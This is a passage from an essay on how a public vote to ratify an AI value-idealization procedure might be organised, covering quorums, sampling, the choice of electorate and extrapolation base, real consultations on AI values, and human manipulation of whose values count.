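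Real referendums show a similar pattern, however. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout*, found that turnout quorums raised abstention by more than ten percentage points in referendums held in EU countries between 1970 and 2007. Herrera and Mattozzi, in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, describe a "quorum paradox", in which turnout would reach the quorum only if there were no quorum. In their model, organisers who want a certain turnout should set the quorum at less than half of it.

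The Council of Europe advises against both turnout and approval quorums, but accepts an approval quorum on matters of fundamental constitutional significance. Ratifying an idealization procedure would surely qualify. The organisers would still have to choose the threshold. The 1.6 billion votes for A in the opening example are 27.5% of adults, so A would meet a quorum of 25% but not one of 30%.

They would also have to say what happens if no procedure reaches the quorum. When an ordinary referendum fails, the existing law usually stays in force, but there is no existing idealization procedure to fall back on. If the developer gets to choose, it has a reason to keep turnout low, just as it would have a reason to prevent a result under a double majority. If the AI stays switched off, people who want no such AI have a reason not to vote. The second default seems safer, since it at least does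 not reward the developer, which is the organisation most able to discourage voting.

### Facebook's worldwide vote

In December 2012 Facebook gave its users seven days to vote on new versions of its governance rules and data policy. The result would bind the company only if more than 30% of users took part. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) reported for the company that 668,872 people voted and that 589,141 of them (88%) wanted to keep the existing rules. Facebook had more than a billion users, so turnout was below 0.07%, and the company adopted the new rules.

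ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) explains that the old rules allowed users to vote on such changes and the new ones did not. About a billion people lost a right to vote partly because they had not used it. Some may not have cared, and others may never have noticed the question, although Schrage says the company publicised it by email and in news feeds. Anyone who realised that the vote needed about 300 million people could also reasonably have decided not to vote.

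Facebook had treated an earlier vote differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reports that 0.32% of roughly 200 million users voted, or about 640,000 people, and that about 75% of them preferred the company's new documents. Facebook waived the 30% threshold and accepted the result. Almost the same number of people voted each time, but Facebook applied the threshold only when voters didn't support the new rules. Two votes don't establish a motive, but they are a good reason to let somebody other than the developer decide whether a ratification counts.

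### Asking a random sample

The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook vote results* quotes a Facebook user who complained that the company had more than enough votes to know what everyone thought. He argued that about 3,000 responses are enough to estimate a whole population's opinion to within 3.5 percentage points. About 800 people would be enough, but only if they were chosen at random, and Facebook's users decided for themselves whether to vote. If opponents of the new rules were ten times as likely to vote as supporters, 88% of voters could have opposed them even though only about 42% of all users did.

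A random sample of 3,000 adults worldwide would usually give a result within two percentage points of the true figure. The organisers could pay these people, provide interpreters and give them a month to study A and B, none of which is feasible for 5.9 billion. People who had never heard of the ballot would be as likely to be selected as anyone else. The organisers could find them without a register, since the World Bank's figures come from nationally representative surveys that reach adults who have no ID.

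People invited to join a sample may also refuse. If only one in ten accepts, the sample is largely self-selected again. A person the organisers never invite has not declined to vote. Her chance of selection was about one in two million, so her absence is no evidence of her views, and she may reasonably deny that 3,000 strangers consented for her.

A month of study would also change the participants' minds, so the exercise would itself be a small idealization. It would resemble procedure A if they studied alone and, at least a little, procedure B if they argued together. The organisers might then favour one procedure through the way they ran the meetings.

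It may be better to use a sample to interpret an ordinary vote. If half the world's adults vote and option A beats option B by 55% to 45%, B would have won with full turnout only if more than 55% of the non-voters preferred it. Interviewers could ask 3,000 randomly chosen non-voters the same question. If they split much as the voters did, low turnout probably did not change the winner. If 65% of them favoured B, the organisers would have good reason to hold a second vote.

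### Compulsory voting in Chile

Compulsory voting makes abstention an offence. Chile switched from voluntary to compulsory voting between two votes on its constitution. In October 2020, turnout was 51% and 78% of voters wanted a new constitution. In September 2022, turnout was 86% and 62% of voters rejected the text that an elected convention had written. The two votes were on different questions, so the results don't show that most of the people who stayed home in 2020 had opposed a new constitution.

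This can't be the whole explanation, because the number of people voting to approve fell from 5.9 million in 2020 to 4.9 million in 2022, even though about 5.5 million more people voted. Extra voters cannot lower that number, so at least a million people who had voted yes in 2020 must have changed sides, spoiled their ballots or not voted in 2022. Voters were also answering a different question in 2022, since someone can want a new constitution and still dislike a particular draft.

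Voluntary voting probably would not have saved the draft either. To win with only as many people voting in 2022 as in 2020, the draft would have needed about 78% of its actual supporters to turn out, but fewer than 48% of its actual opponents. That 30-point gap is much larger than the one in 2020, when left-leaning Chileans reported voting at a rate 17 points higher than right-leaning ones. The political scientists Lautaro Cella and Eli Rau, who give the 2020 figure in Good Authority (2022), call even that gap unusual for Chile. They attribute it to divisions on the right in 2020, and think that left and right would have turned out at fairly even rates in 2022 without compulsion.

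They do think compulsory voting made the defeat larger, because undecided people who have to vote tend to choose the status quo. The final polls gave the No side a 12-point lead, with 13% undecided. If the undecided had split four to one against the draft, No would have had about 60%, close to the actual 62%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since other voters may also have changed their minds in the last weeks.

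Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez, in *Rethinking the Role of Issue-Voting in Referenda*, looked for the causes in a national survey during the campaign. They asked each person to choose between four pairs of imaginary constitutions, with features such as the pension system and the status of indigenous nations varied at random. Left-wing supporters of the draft tended to like its features, but most other people were indifferent to them. The government's unpopularity, distrust of the convention and cues from political parties mattered more than one would expect in such an important vote.

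So high turnout did not guarantee that Chileans were judging the text. Voters in a ratification might likewise use the choice between A and B to reward or punish the developer. Compulsory voting would add people with little interest in either procedure, and it is hard to predict how they would vote on a ballot with no status quo option. It would also depend on nearly 200 governments being willing to fine citizens who do not vote.

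### Whether being counted makes up for not voting

CEV would still take account of non-voters' values, because it starts from everyone alive. It also gives extra weight to strong idealized preferences, so a non-voter who cares deeply about one thing could affect the outcome more through her values than through one vote among billions. If she did not vote because she was content to leave the procedure to others, she has little reason to complain.

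It is less clear that this is enough for people who were kept from the polls. It partly answers Baum's objection, since the AI would measure the values the ballot missed. A government could not so easily remove its citizens from the extrapolation base by closing polling stations. But Baum warns that if the AI follows the values of everyone currently alive, a government could bias it by killing people who disagree.

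But suppose officials stop the forty fishers from voting, and the sixty people who live away from the coast narrowly choose procedure A. The fishers are in the extrapolation base whether or not they vote, but A leads to private plots, whereas B would have kept the commons. The officials changed the result by denying the fishers a say in how the AI would interpret their values.

The AI might supply the missing votes by predicting them. To predict how each fisher would vote after learning more, it would again have to choose between A and B first. It could avoid this by predicting how she would have voted on the day, with only the knowledge she had. That might work for a fisher who had followed the campaign but found the polling station closed. It would not work for one who had never heard of A or B, because she had no opinion to predict.

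## Testing whether the choice of voters settles the result

Before a ratification, the organisers could also predict how each possible electorate would choose between procedures A and B, and see whether the winner changes. If it doesn't, the dispute over who should vote matters less than it seems.

### Three claims about electorates and winners

People who complain that the choice of voters settles the result may mean that whoever picks the electorate can pick the winner. This is nearly always true if the organiser is free to enrol anyone. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people favour A and 100 favour B. An organiser who wants B to win can enrol only those 100, and B wins unanimously. But few people would accept that electorate, because the only reason for choosing it is the result it gives.

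It is more worrying if defensible electorates disagree. An electorate is defensible here if somebody can justify it by a general rule that doesn't mention A or B, such as "every adult" or "the citizens of whichever country builds the AI". Suppose 40 of the 1,000 people live in the developer's country, and 30 of them favour A. Of the 960 people abroad, 380 favour A and 580 favour B. A wins a national vote by 30 to 10, but B wins a world vote by 590 to 410. Asking the electorates who should vote would not help if each endorsed itself.

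All defensible electorates may instead agree. If A wins among the developer's fellow citizens, among all adults and in a vote of states, B's supporters can't blame the choice of voters for their defeat. People who were excluded may still object that nobody asked them, even though their votes wouldn't have changed the result.

When a ballot has two options, any disagreement between defensible electorates lets the organiser choose the winner. With three options, one may lose in every defensible electorate, and merging two electorates can produce a winner that neither would have chosen. Suppose two groups have 95 voters each. In the first, 50 choose A and 45 choose a compromise, C. In the second, 50 choose B and 45 choose C. If the two groups vote together, C wins with 90 votes, against 50 each for A and B.

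### When the excluded people could change the winner

For two options, a short calculation shows what it would take for the excluded people to reverse the result. Count the electorate as 1, and let p be the share of it that favours A. Let x be the number of excluded people for each voter, and q the share of the excluded who favour A. If everyone votes, A gets p + xq votes out of 1 + x. B wins if that is less than half, which means

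q < (1 + x − 2p) / (2x).

Suppose only the United States votes, and 70% of its voters choose A. About 23 people live elsewhere for each person in the United States, so the threshold for A's support among the excluded is (1 + 23 − 1.4) / 46, or 49.1%. If 49% of the excluded favour A and 51% favour B, including them makes B the winner, because B's two-point lead abroad outweighs A's 40-point lead in the United States. Even if every American chose A, B would win a worldwide vote if 47% of people elsewhere chose A and the rest chose B.

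Now suppose all the world's adults vote, A wins with 55%, and people dispute whether to admit 16- and 17-year-olds. They would add a little under 5% to the electorate. Rounding up to x = 0.05, the threshold is (1.05 − 1.1) / 0.1, or −50%. Support for A cannot fall below zero, so the teenagers' votes cannot reverse the result. If they all chose B, A would still have 52.4%. In general, excluded people can change the winner only if they outnumber the majority's lead in votes.

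The table shows the formula's results for several electorates, assuming that everyone entitled to vote does so and that adults make up about the same share of each country's population.

| Who votes | Who is left out | Excluded people per voter | B wins if A's support among the excluded is below (A has 55% of voters) | The same, if A has 70% of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | Everyone else | 23 | 49.8% | 49.1% |
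| China | Everyone else | 4.9 | 49.0% | 45.9% |
| All adults | Children, if proxies voted for them | 0.41 | 38% | 1% |
| Adults with official ID | Adults without it | 0.07 | No reversal possible | No reversal possible |

An organiser with limited time should therefore worry most about nationality. Leaving out adults without documents may be just as unfair to each of them, but it could change the winner only if A's lead were under about seven points.

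Giving foreigners a smaller vote would hardly protect the American result. If each foreign vote counted for half an American one, x would fall from 23 to 11.5, and the threshold from 49.1% to 48.3%. The organisers would have to cut each foreign vote to less than a fiftieth of an American one to make the threshold zero when A has 70% at home.

To use the formula, the organisers would have to poll the excluded people on how they would vote. If the threshold is 49.1% and the true figure is 48%, they can't reliably distinguish the two with a sample of 3,000, because the margin of error is nearly two points. They would need more than 8,000 people. The choice of electorate also affects the campaign. If Kenyans could vote, campaigners would explain A and B to them, and some of those who answered the poll would change their minds.

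If option A wins separately in every country, it also wins in any electorate made up of whole countries, because its leads add up. The same is true of age groups. Organisers therefore don't have to test each of these combinations. This shortcut works when the result depends only on adding up each option's votes. It can fail under instant-runoff voting, where voters rank the options and the least popular drops out in each round, because an option can win in two groups separately and lose when they vote together.

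The shortcut requires results for each group as well as a total. Landemore would similarly break down her proposed global consultation by region to show where preferences diverge, which a single world average would hide. She expects, for instance, more emphasis on data privacy and precaution in the West, and more on development and control over data in Africa and India.

### When the voters are also the extrapolation base

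So far the electorate has affected the outcome only by choosing the procedure. It would have a second effect if the organisers also used the voter roll as the extrapolation base, because the AI would then idealize only the voters' values. People left off the roll would lose their influence over both the choice of procedure and its result.

The example of the forty fishers and sixty inland people shows how much the choice of voters can matter. The table gives the result if the AI idealizes the values of everyone, only the inland people, or only the fishers.

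| Extrapolation base | Result under A | Result under B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 people | Private plots, 55–45 | Commons, 65–35 |
| Only the sixty | Private plots, 35–25 | Private plots, 35–25 |
| Only the forty fishers | Tie, 20–20 | Commons, 40–0 |

If the base is only the sixty, the coast becomes private plots whichever procedure wins. An organiser who wanted that result could hold a fair vote among all 100 people, accept their choice of B, and then idealize only the sixty's values.

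The formula for the excluded voters also works with idealized values in place of votes. Private plots have 58% support among the sixty, and there are two fishers for every three of them. Including the fishers reverses the result if fewer than 37.5% of them, or 15 people, would want plots on reflection. Under Procedure A, 20 would, so the result stands, but under Procedure B none would, so it changes. The organisers therefore have to choose a procedure before they can find out whether leaving out the fishers matters.

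In 2020, Baum gave a more ordinary example of how choosing whose values to count can settle an outcome. A self-driving car could learn how to drive from its passengers, who gain from arriving sooner, or from everyone, including people who breathe the air outside. He cites a study in which energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. Designers who count only the passengers' values have largely chosen the faster car, even if they never discuss speed.

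A small group might matter more if idealized values are combined by a rule other than a majority count. An excluded group of 5% can't overturn a 55% majority in a vote. But CEV gives extra weight to strong wishes, so including that group in the base might lead the AI to do nothing. The organisers would then have to test whether the AI divides the coast, protects the commons or does nothing.

Fixing the base separately, for example as everyone alive regardless of who votes, could avoid most of this. Yudkowsky's and Arbital's proposals both do so. But the ballot must not include options that change the base. If one option were "procedure B, applied only to citizens of the developer's country", a national electorate could vote everyone else out of the base.

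### Whether idealized values would converge

The choice of voters would matter much less if people came to want the same things once they knew more and had reflected longer. Yudkowsky left open whether they would. He suggested that an AI running CEV might survey the possible starting points and end states to see whether one was clearly best. If several did equally well by their own standards, he was content with any of them "as long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live". That may satisfy someone who would be happy in all of them, but a fisher who would lose the commons in one and keep it in another has reason to care which she gets.

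Convergence could make the choice of voters irrelevant even if people stayed far from unanimous. If every country's people would split 55 to 45 in favour of private plots after reflection, any electorate made up of whole countries would give the same result. But groups can move much closer together without ending up on the same side of 50%, and then the choice of voters still matters. Suppose 70% of Americans and 40% of everyone else now favour some policy. If idealization halves the gap, to 62.5% and 47.5%, an American electorate still supports the policy and a world electorate still rejects it.

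Yudkowsky thought that a whole population might be easier to predict than a single person. In his example, an AI is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition. Such broad agreement would settle many disputes about the base. If 80% of humankind agrees, the 20% who disagree can form a majority only in a group containing less than 40% of humankind. A base of all adults, who are 71% of people, would therefore give the same result, but a purely American or Chinese base might not. If only 55% of humankind agreed, a base would have to include more than 90% of people to guarantee the same majority.

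He gave little reason to expect so much agreement. The wish to be a better person seemed to him universal across cultures, but he called his own reasoning on this point worthless because it rested on intuition. He also thought it quite unlikely that there was one grand moral theory for everyone to discover. His imaginary al-Qaeda programmers expected humankind to converge on Islam if the AI extrapolated far enough, which suggests that people can easily mistake their own values for the ones everybody would reach.

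Even strong convergence would address only the second way the electorate matters. Voters would choose between A and B using their current opinions, so a national vote and a world vote could still approve different methods. This would be harmless if A and B led to the same outcome, but then there would be little reason to vote on them. If they lead to different outcomes, as they do on the coast, idealized values don't converge across methods, and the organisers still need to know whether the choice of electorate determines which method wins.

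### How much the sample matters for present opinions

Nobody can yet measure idealized values, but researchers have tested how much it matters whose present opinions they collect. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who rated answers from 21 AI language models in 8,011 conversations. The conversations took place in late 2023, so the models are long out of date. But the researchers also used the data in an experiment that resembles a ratification.

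In simulations, they drew a small group from a sample of Americans chosen to match the census, used the group's average ratings to pick one model for everybody, and measured how well that model suited other Americans. They repeated this many times with random groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people. They also drew groups of 100 that contained only men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over.

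Smaller random groups were more likely to pick a model that suited people badly. Groups drawn from one part of the population tended to pick models that suited the rest of the population less well. Groups of white people seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than random groups of the same size did. An organiser who looked only at that average would have judged the all-white electorate an improvement, even though its choices were worse for non-white people.

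No choice of voters could have pleased most people in this experiment. Even the best model for the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when its answer was shown. That is partly because participants chose from up to four answers. If they had voted between only two, one would have won a majority.

Opinions also varied by region. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia. Some of this may be chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings of the top ten models were very noisy in samples of 100 people. Their participants were also English speakers who do paid online tasks, which probably makes them more alike than a random sample of people from the same countries would be.

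The effect of choosing different voters also seems to depend on the question. Participants mostly agreed that an AI should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They rated the importance of an AI being aligned with their values at 54 on average, and their answers varied widely. A badly chosen electorate might therefore do little harm in a vote on accuracy but much more in a vote on values.

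The Moral Machine, an older and far larger exercise, was an online game in which players decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 on nearly 40 million decisions by players in 233 countries and territories. Players generally preferred to spare more lives and younger lives, but the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan and Indonesia. Those countries might still have voted with the rest, because a weaker preference can change the winner of a vote only if a group's majority switches sides. The players were also self-selected, as Facebook's voters were.

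### Consultations by AI developers

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and a partner organisation asked 1,002 American adults in 2023 to suggest principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. The participants matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, but the organisers screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends. A pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter was reasonable, but using it also meant deciding who could vote.

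The participants cast 38,252 votes, and their answers fell into two clusters. The organisers multiplied the levels of support in the two clusters to give each statement a score. A statement with 90% support in one cluster and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just under the level that turned out to be needed. One with 98% support in the larger cluster and 40% in the smaller would score 0.39 and fail, however large the first cluster was. This method protects a minority only if it is in the sample. For example, a statement with 90% support in both clusters would score 0.81, but adding a third group with 60% support would cut the score to 0.49.

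The public's principles overlapped by only about half with Anthropic's own. They put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid. This is some evidence that a developer's staff and the public of its own country would write different rules. The models trained on the two sets of principles differed less than the principles did, scoring about equally on tests of language and mathematics, though the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. Huang and colleagues, who consulted only US adults, add that the resulting principles are unlikely to reflect the views of other publics.

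OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a consultation in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked possible answers to difficult prompts. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's published rules for its models, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

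We can't tell from that average whether different electorates would agree. It would be 80% whether agreement was 80% everywhere or 95% among the American third of participants and 72.5% among the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreement among participants can reveal cultural divides, but left this for later research. All participants also had to read English, though they could explain their answers in their own language.

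A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing whether one group can represent another. The researchers scored new answers using criteria the original participants had written, then asked 685 of those participants and 297 new people from 31 countries to rank the answers. The scores correctly predicted which of two answers a person would prefer a little over 60% of the time, and were about as accurate for the new people as for those who had written the criteria.

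This result gives mild support to the hope that defensible electorates agree. But random guessing would be right half the time, so the criteria did not predict either group very well. The 297 people came from 31 countries, an average of fewer than ten per country, which is too few to detect a country that differed sharply from the others. Hitzig and colleagues themselves warn that different populations lead to different criteria and scores.

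### What people say about AI making the rules

A 2026 consultation by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that studies public input into technology, asked about something closer to value idealization. It put questions about AI and democracy to 1,103 people in 69 countries. Of these, 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it made more accurate decisions than humans. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions on their behalf, and only 8.4% wanted a human to. Most people apparently objected to having anyone else, human or AI, decide for them.

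These people were not a representative sample of humankind. The organisation recruited them online, and 67% were under 35, compared with a little over a third of the world's adults. After a correction for age, the two-thirds majority would still be a majority unless opinion differed enormously between generations. It would fall to 50% if about 82% of the younger participants held this view and only 33% of the older ones did. But the survey did not include people without reliable internet access, and correcting for age cannot show what they think.

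A defender of idealization could say that an AI acting on what people would want after reflection carries out their decision rather than replacing it. Nobody asked the participants whether they accept this argument. If most would not, the choice of options could matter more than the choice of electorate. Every electorate might prefer "neither" to both A and B, and a ballot without that option could not record their only point of agreement.

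These consultations measured people's current opinions about chatbots, cars and government, and gave participants little time to reconsider them. None asked people to choose between procedures for idealizing their values. The results show that the choice of sample can affect the outcome and that people disagree more about values than about accuracy, but they can't be used to estimate q in the formula.

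Researchers could test this by describing the fishers and the coast to random samples in a dozen countries, explaining that A idealizes people separately and B idealizes them together, and asking which method people would want an AI to use for everyone. They could ask again after a day of discussion. If each country favoured the same method both times, the choice between national and global electorates would probably not settle the result. Researchers would need to vary the example, because people might choose B only out of sympathy for fishers.

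### Choosing a defensible electorate for a bad reason

Such a study would also help anyone who wanted to rig the vote. In a 2024 paper on how people could manipulate the values an AI adopts, Baum points out that designers have several ethically defensible ways to decide whose values count. They might choose the one with the strongest moral case, or they might work out which is most likely to produce the outcome they want and then defend it with respectable arguments.

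This kind of manipulation is hard to prove. Baum gives the example of statehood for the District of Columbia, on which American parties have taken positions that match their electoral interests. There are sincere arguments on both sides, so nobody can tell from an argument alone whether the person making it would still do so if the district voted the other way. Similarly, a developer that wanted A might argue for a national vote on the grounds that only a state can enforce the result. That is a good argument, and it would be equally good if the developer had adopted it only after a national poll showed A ahead.

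Yudkowsky worried about a similar problem in his own plan. He would call it gerrymandering if programmers ran one version of CEV, disliked the predicted result and tried others until they found one that suited them especially well. But he was willing to allow about three attempts, in case the first went badly wrong. A choice among three possibilities gives a programmer about 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where one bit is a choice between two alternatives. That allowance is too generous for electorates. If two defensible electorates disagree about A and B, an organiser who knows this can decide the vote by choosing between them, which takes only one bit.

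Baum's warning that people could change who counts by killing those who disagree also applies between countries. If one country built an AI to follow the values of everyone alive, a better-armed rival could kill that country's people, and the AI would adopt the values of the survivors. He thinks the prohibition on murder would usually deter this, but a state might take extreme measures if it expected a very powerful AI to act on values it hated. It might also miscalculate, for instance by starting a nuclear war that ruined its own climate.

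The organisers could remove that incentive by defining the base as everyone alive on a past date, although the AI would then need a record of what people who had since died valued. This would not correct for killings before that date. Baum notes that Indigenous peoples would be a much larger share of humankind if colonisers had not killed so many of them, though imported diseases make the number hard to estimate. Because Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nature and future generations, counting only people alive today may give both too little weight. He argues that an AI that ignores this history in effect accepts that might makes right.

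Not every attempt to change the electorate is wrong. Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that shifts society's combined values towards what the person acting wants, which includes the campaign for women's suffrage. He suggests judging each case by whether an existing democratic process supports it, whether it leads to a better rule about who counts, and whether it is right by some independent moral theory. Someone who campaigns for a worldwide vote because she expects foreigners to choose B would pass the second test if a worldwide vote is the better rule, so her motive justifies checking her argument but not rejecting it.

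The second test cannot detect every wrong. If only living adults count, a killer has not broken the rule about who counts, because his victims no longer belong to the group. Baum concludes that designers need a standard for judging manipulation that doesn't come from society's combined values, because manipulation changes those values. He also suggests limiting which decisions depend on those values. For example, an AI might mainly try to increase people's well-being and follow society's wishes wherever doing so wouldn't seriously reduce it. The choice of voters would then have less effect, but somebody would have to choose the limit.

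### A checklist for organisers

An organiser who polls each possible electorate before choosing one knows enough to pick the winner. Whether the electorate is chosen before or after the polling therefore matters as much as the arithmetic.

1. **List the electorates first.** Before anyone polls people about A and B, publish every electorate that has serious defenders, with the general rule behind each. Let critics add to the list.
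2. **Choose the official electorate and the counting rule.** Fix the options, the weights and any quorum at the same time, and say what will happen if the electorates on the list turn out to disagree. The organisers might promise a second vote, for example, or a search for a compromise procedure.
3. **Fix the extrapolation base separately.** Define it by a past date and keep it out of the organisers' hands after the vote.
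4. **Give the polling to someone else.** A body independent of the developer should draw random samples from every group that appears in one electorate but not in another. It should include people without internet access or documents, and give everyone the same explanation of A and B.
5. **Calculate the threshold for each excluded group.** If the group's support for A is within the poll's margin of error of the threshold, treat the result as unknown and interview more people.
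6. **Test combinations of groups.** Two small groups that can't reverse the result separately may be able to do so together. If A leads by eight points, for example, neither of two groups that are each 5% as large as the electorate could make B the winner, but both together could.
7. **Repeat the test on the output.** Before the AI acts, have it work out what the winning procedure would recommend if it left out each large group in turn. If leaving out the fishers changes what happens to the coast, their place in the base has decided the matter, and the organisers should be able to say why they are in it.
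8. **Publish the results by group, including the awkward ones.** People who lost should be able to check whether they would have won under another defensible roll.
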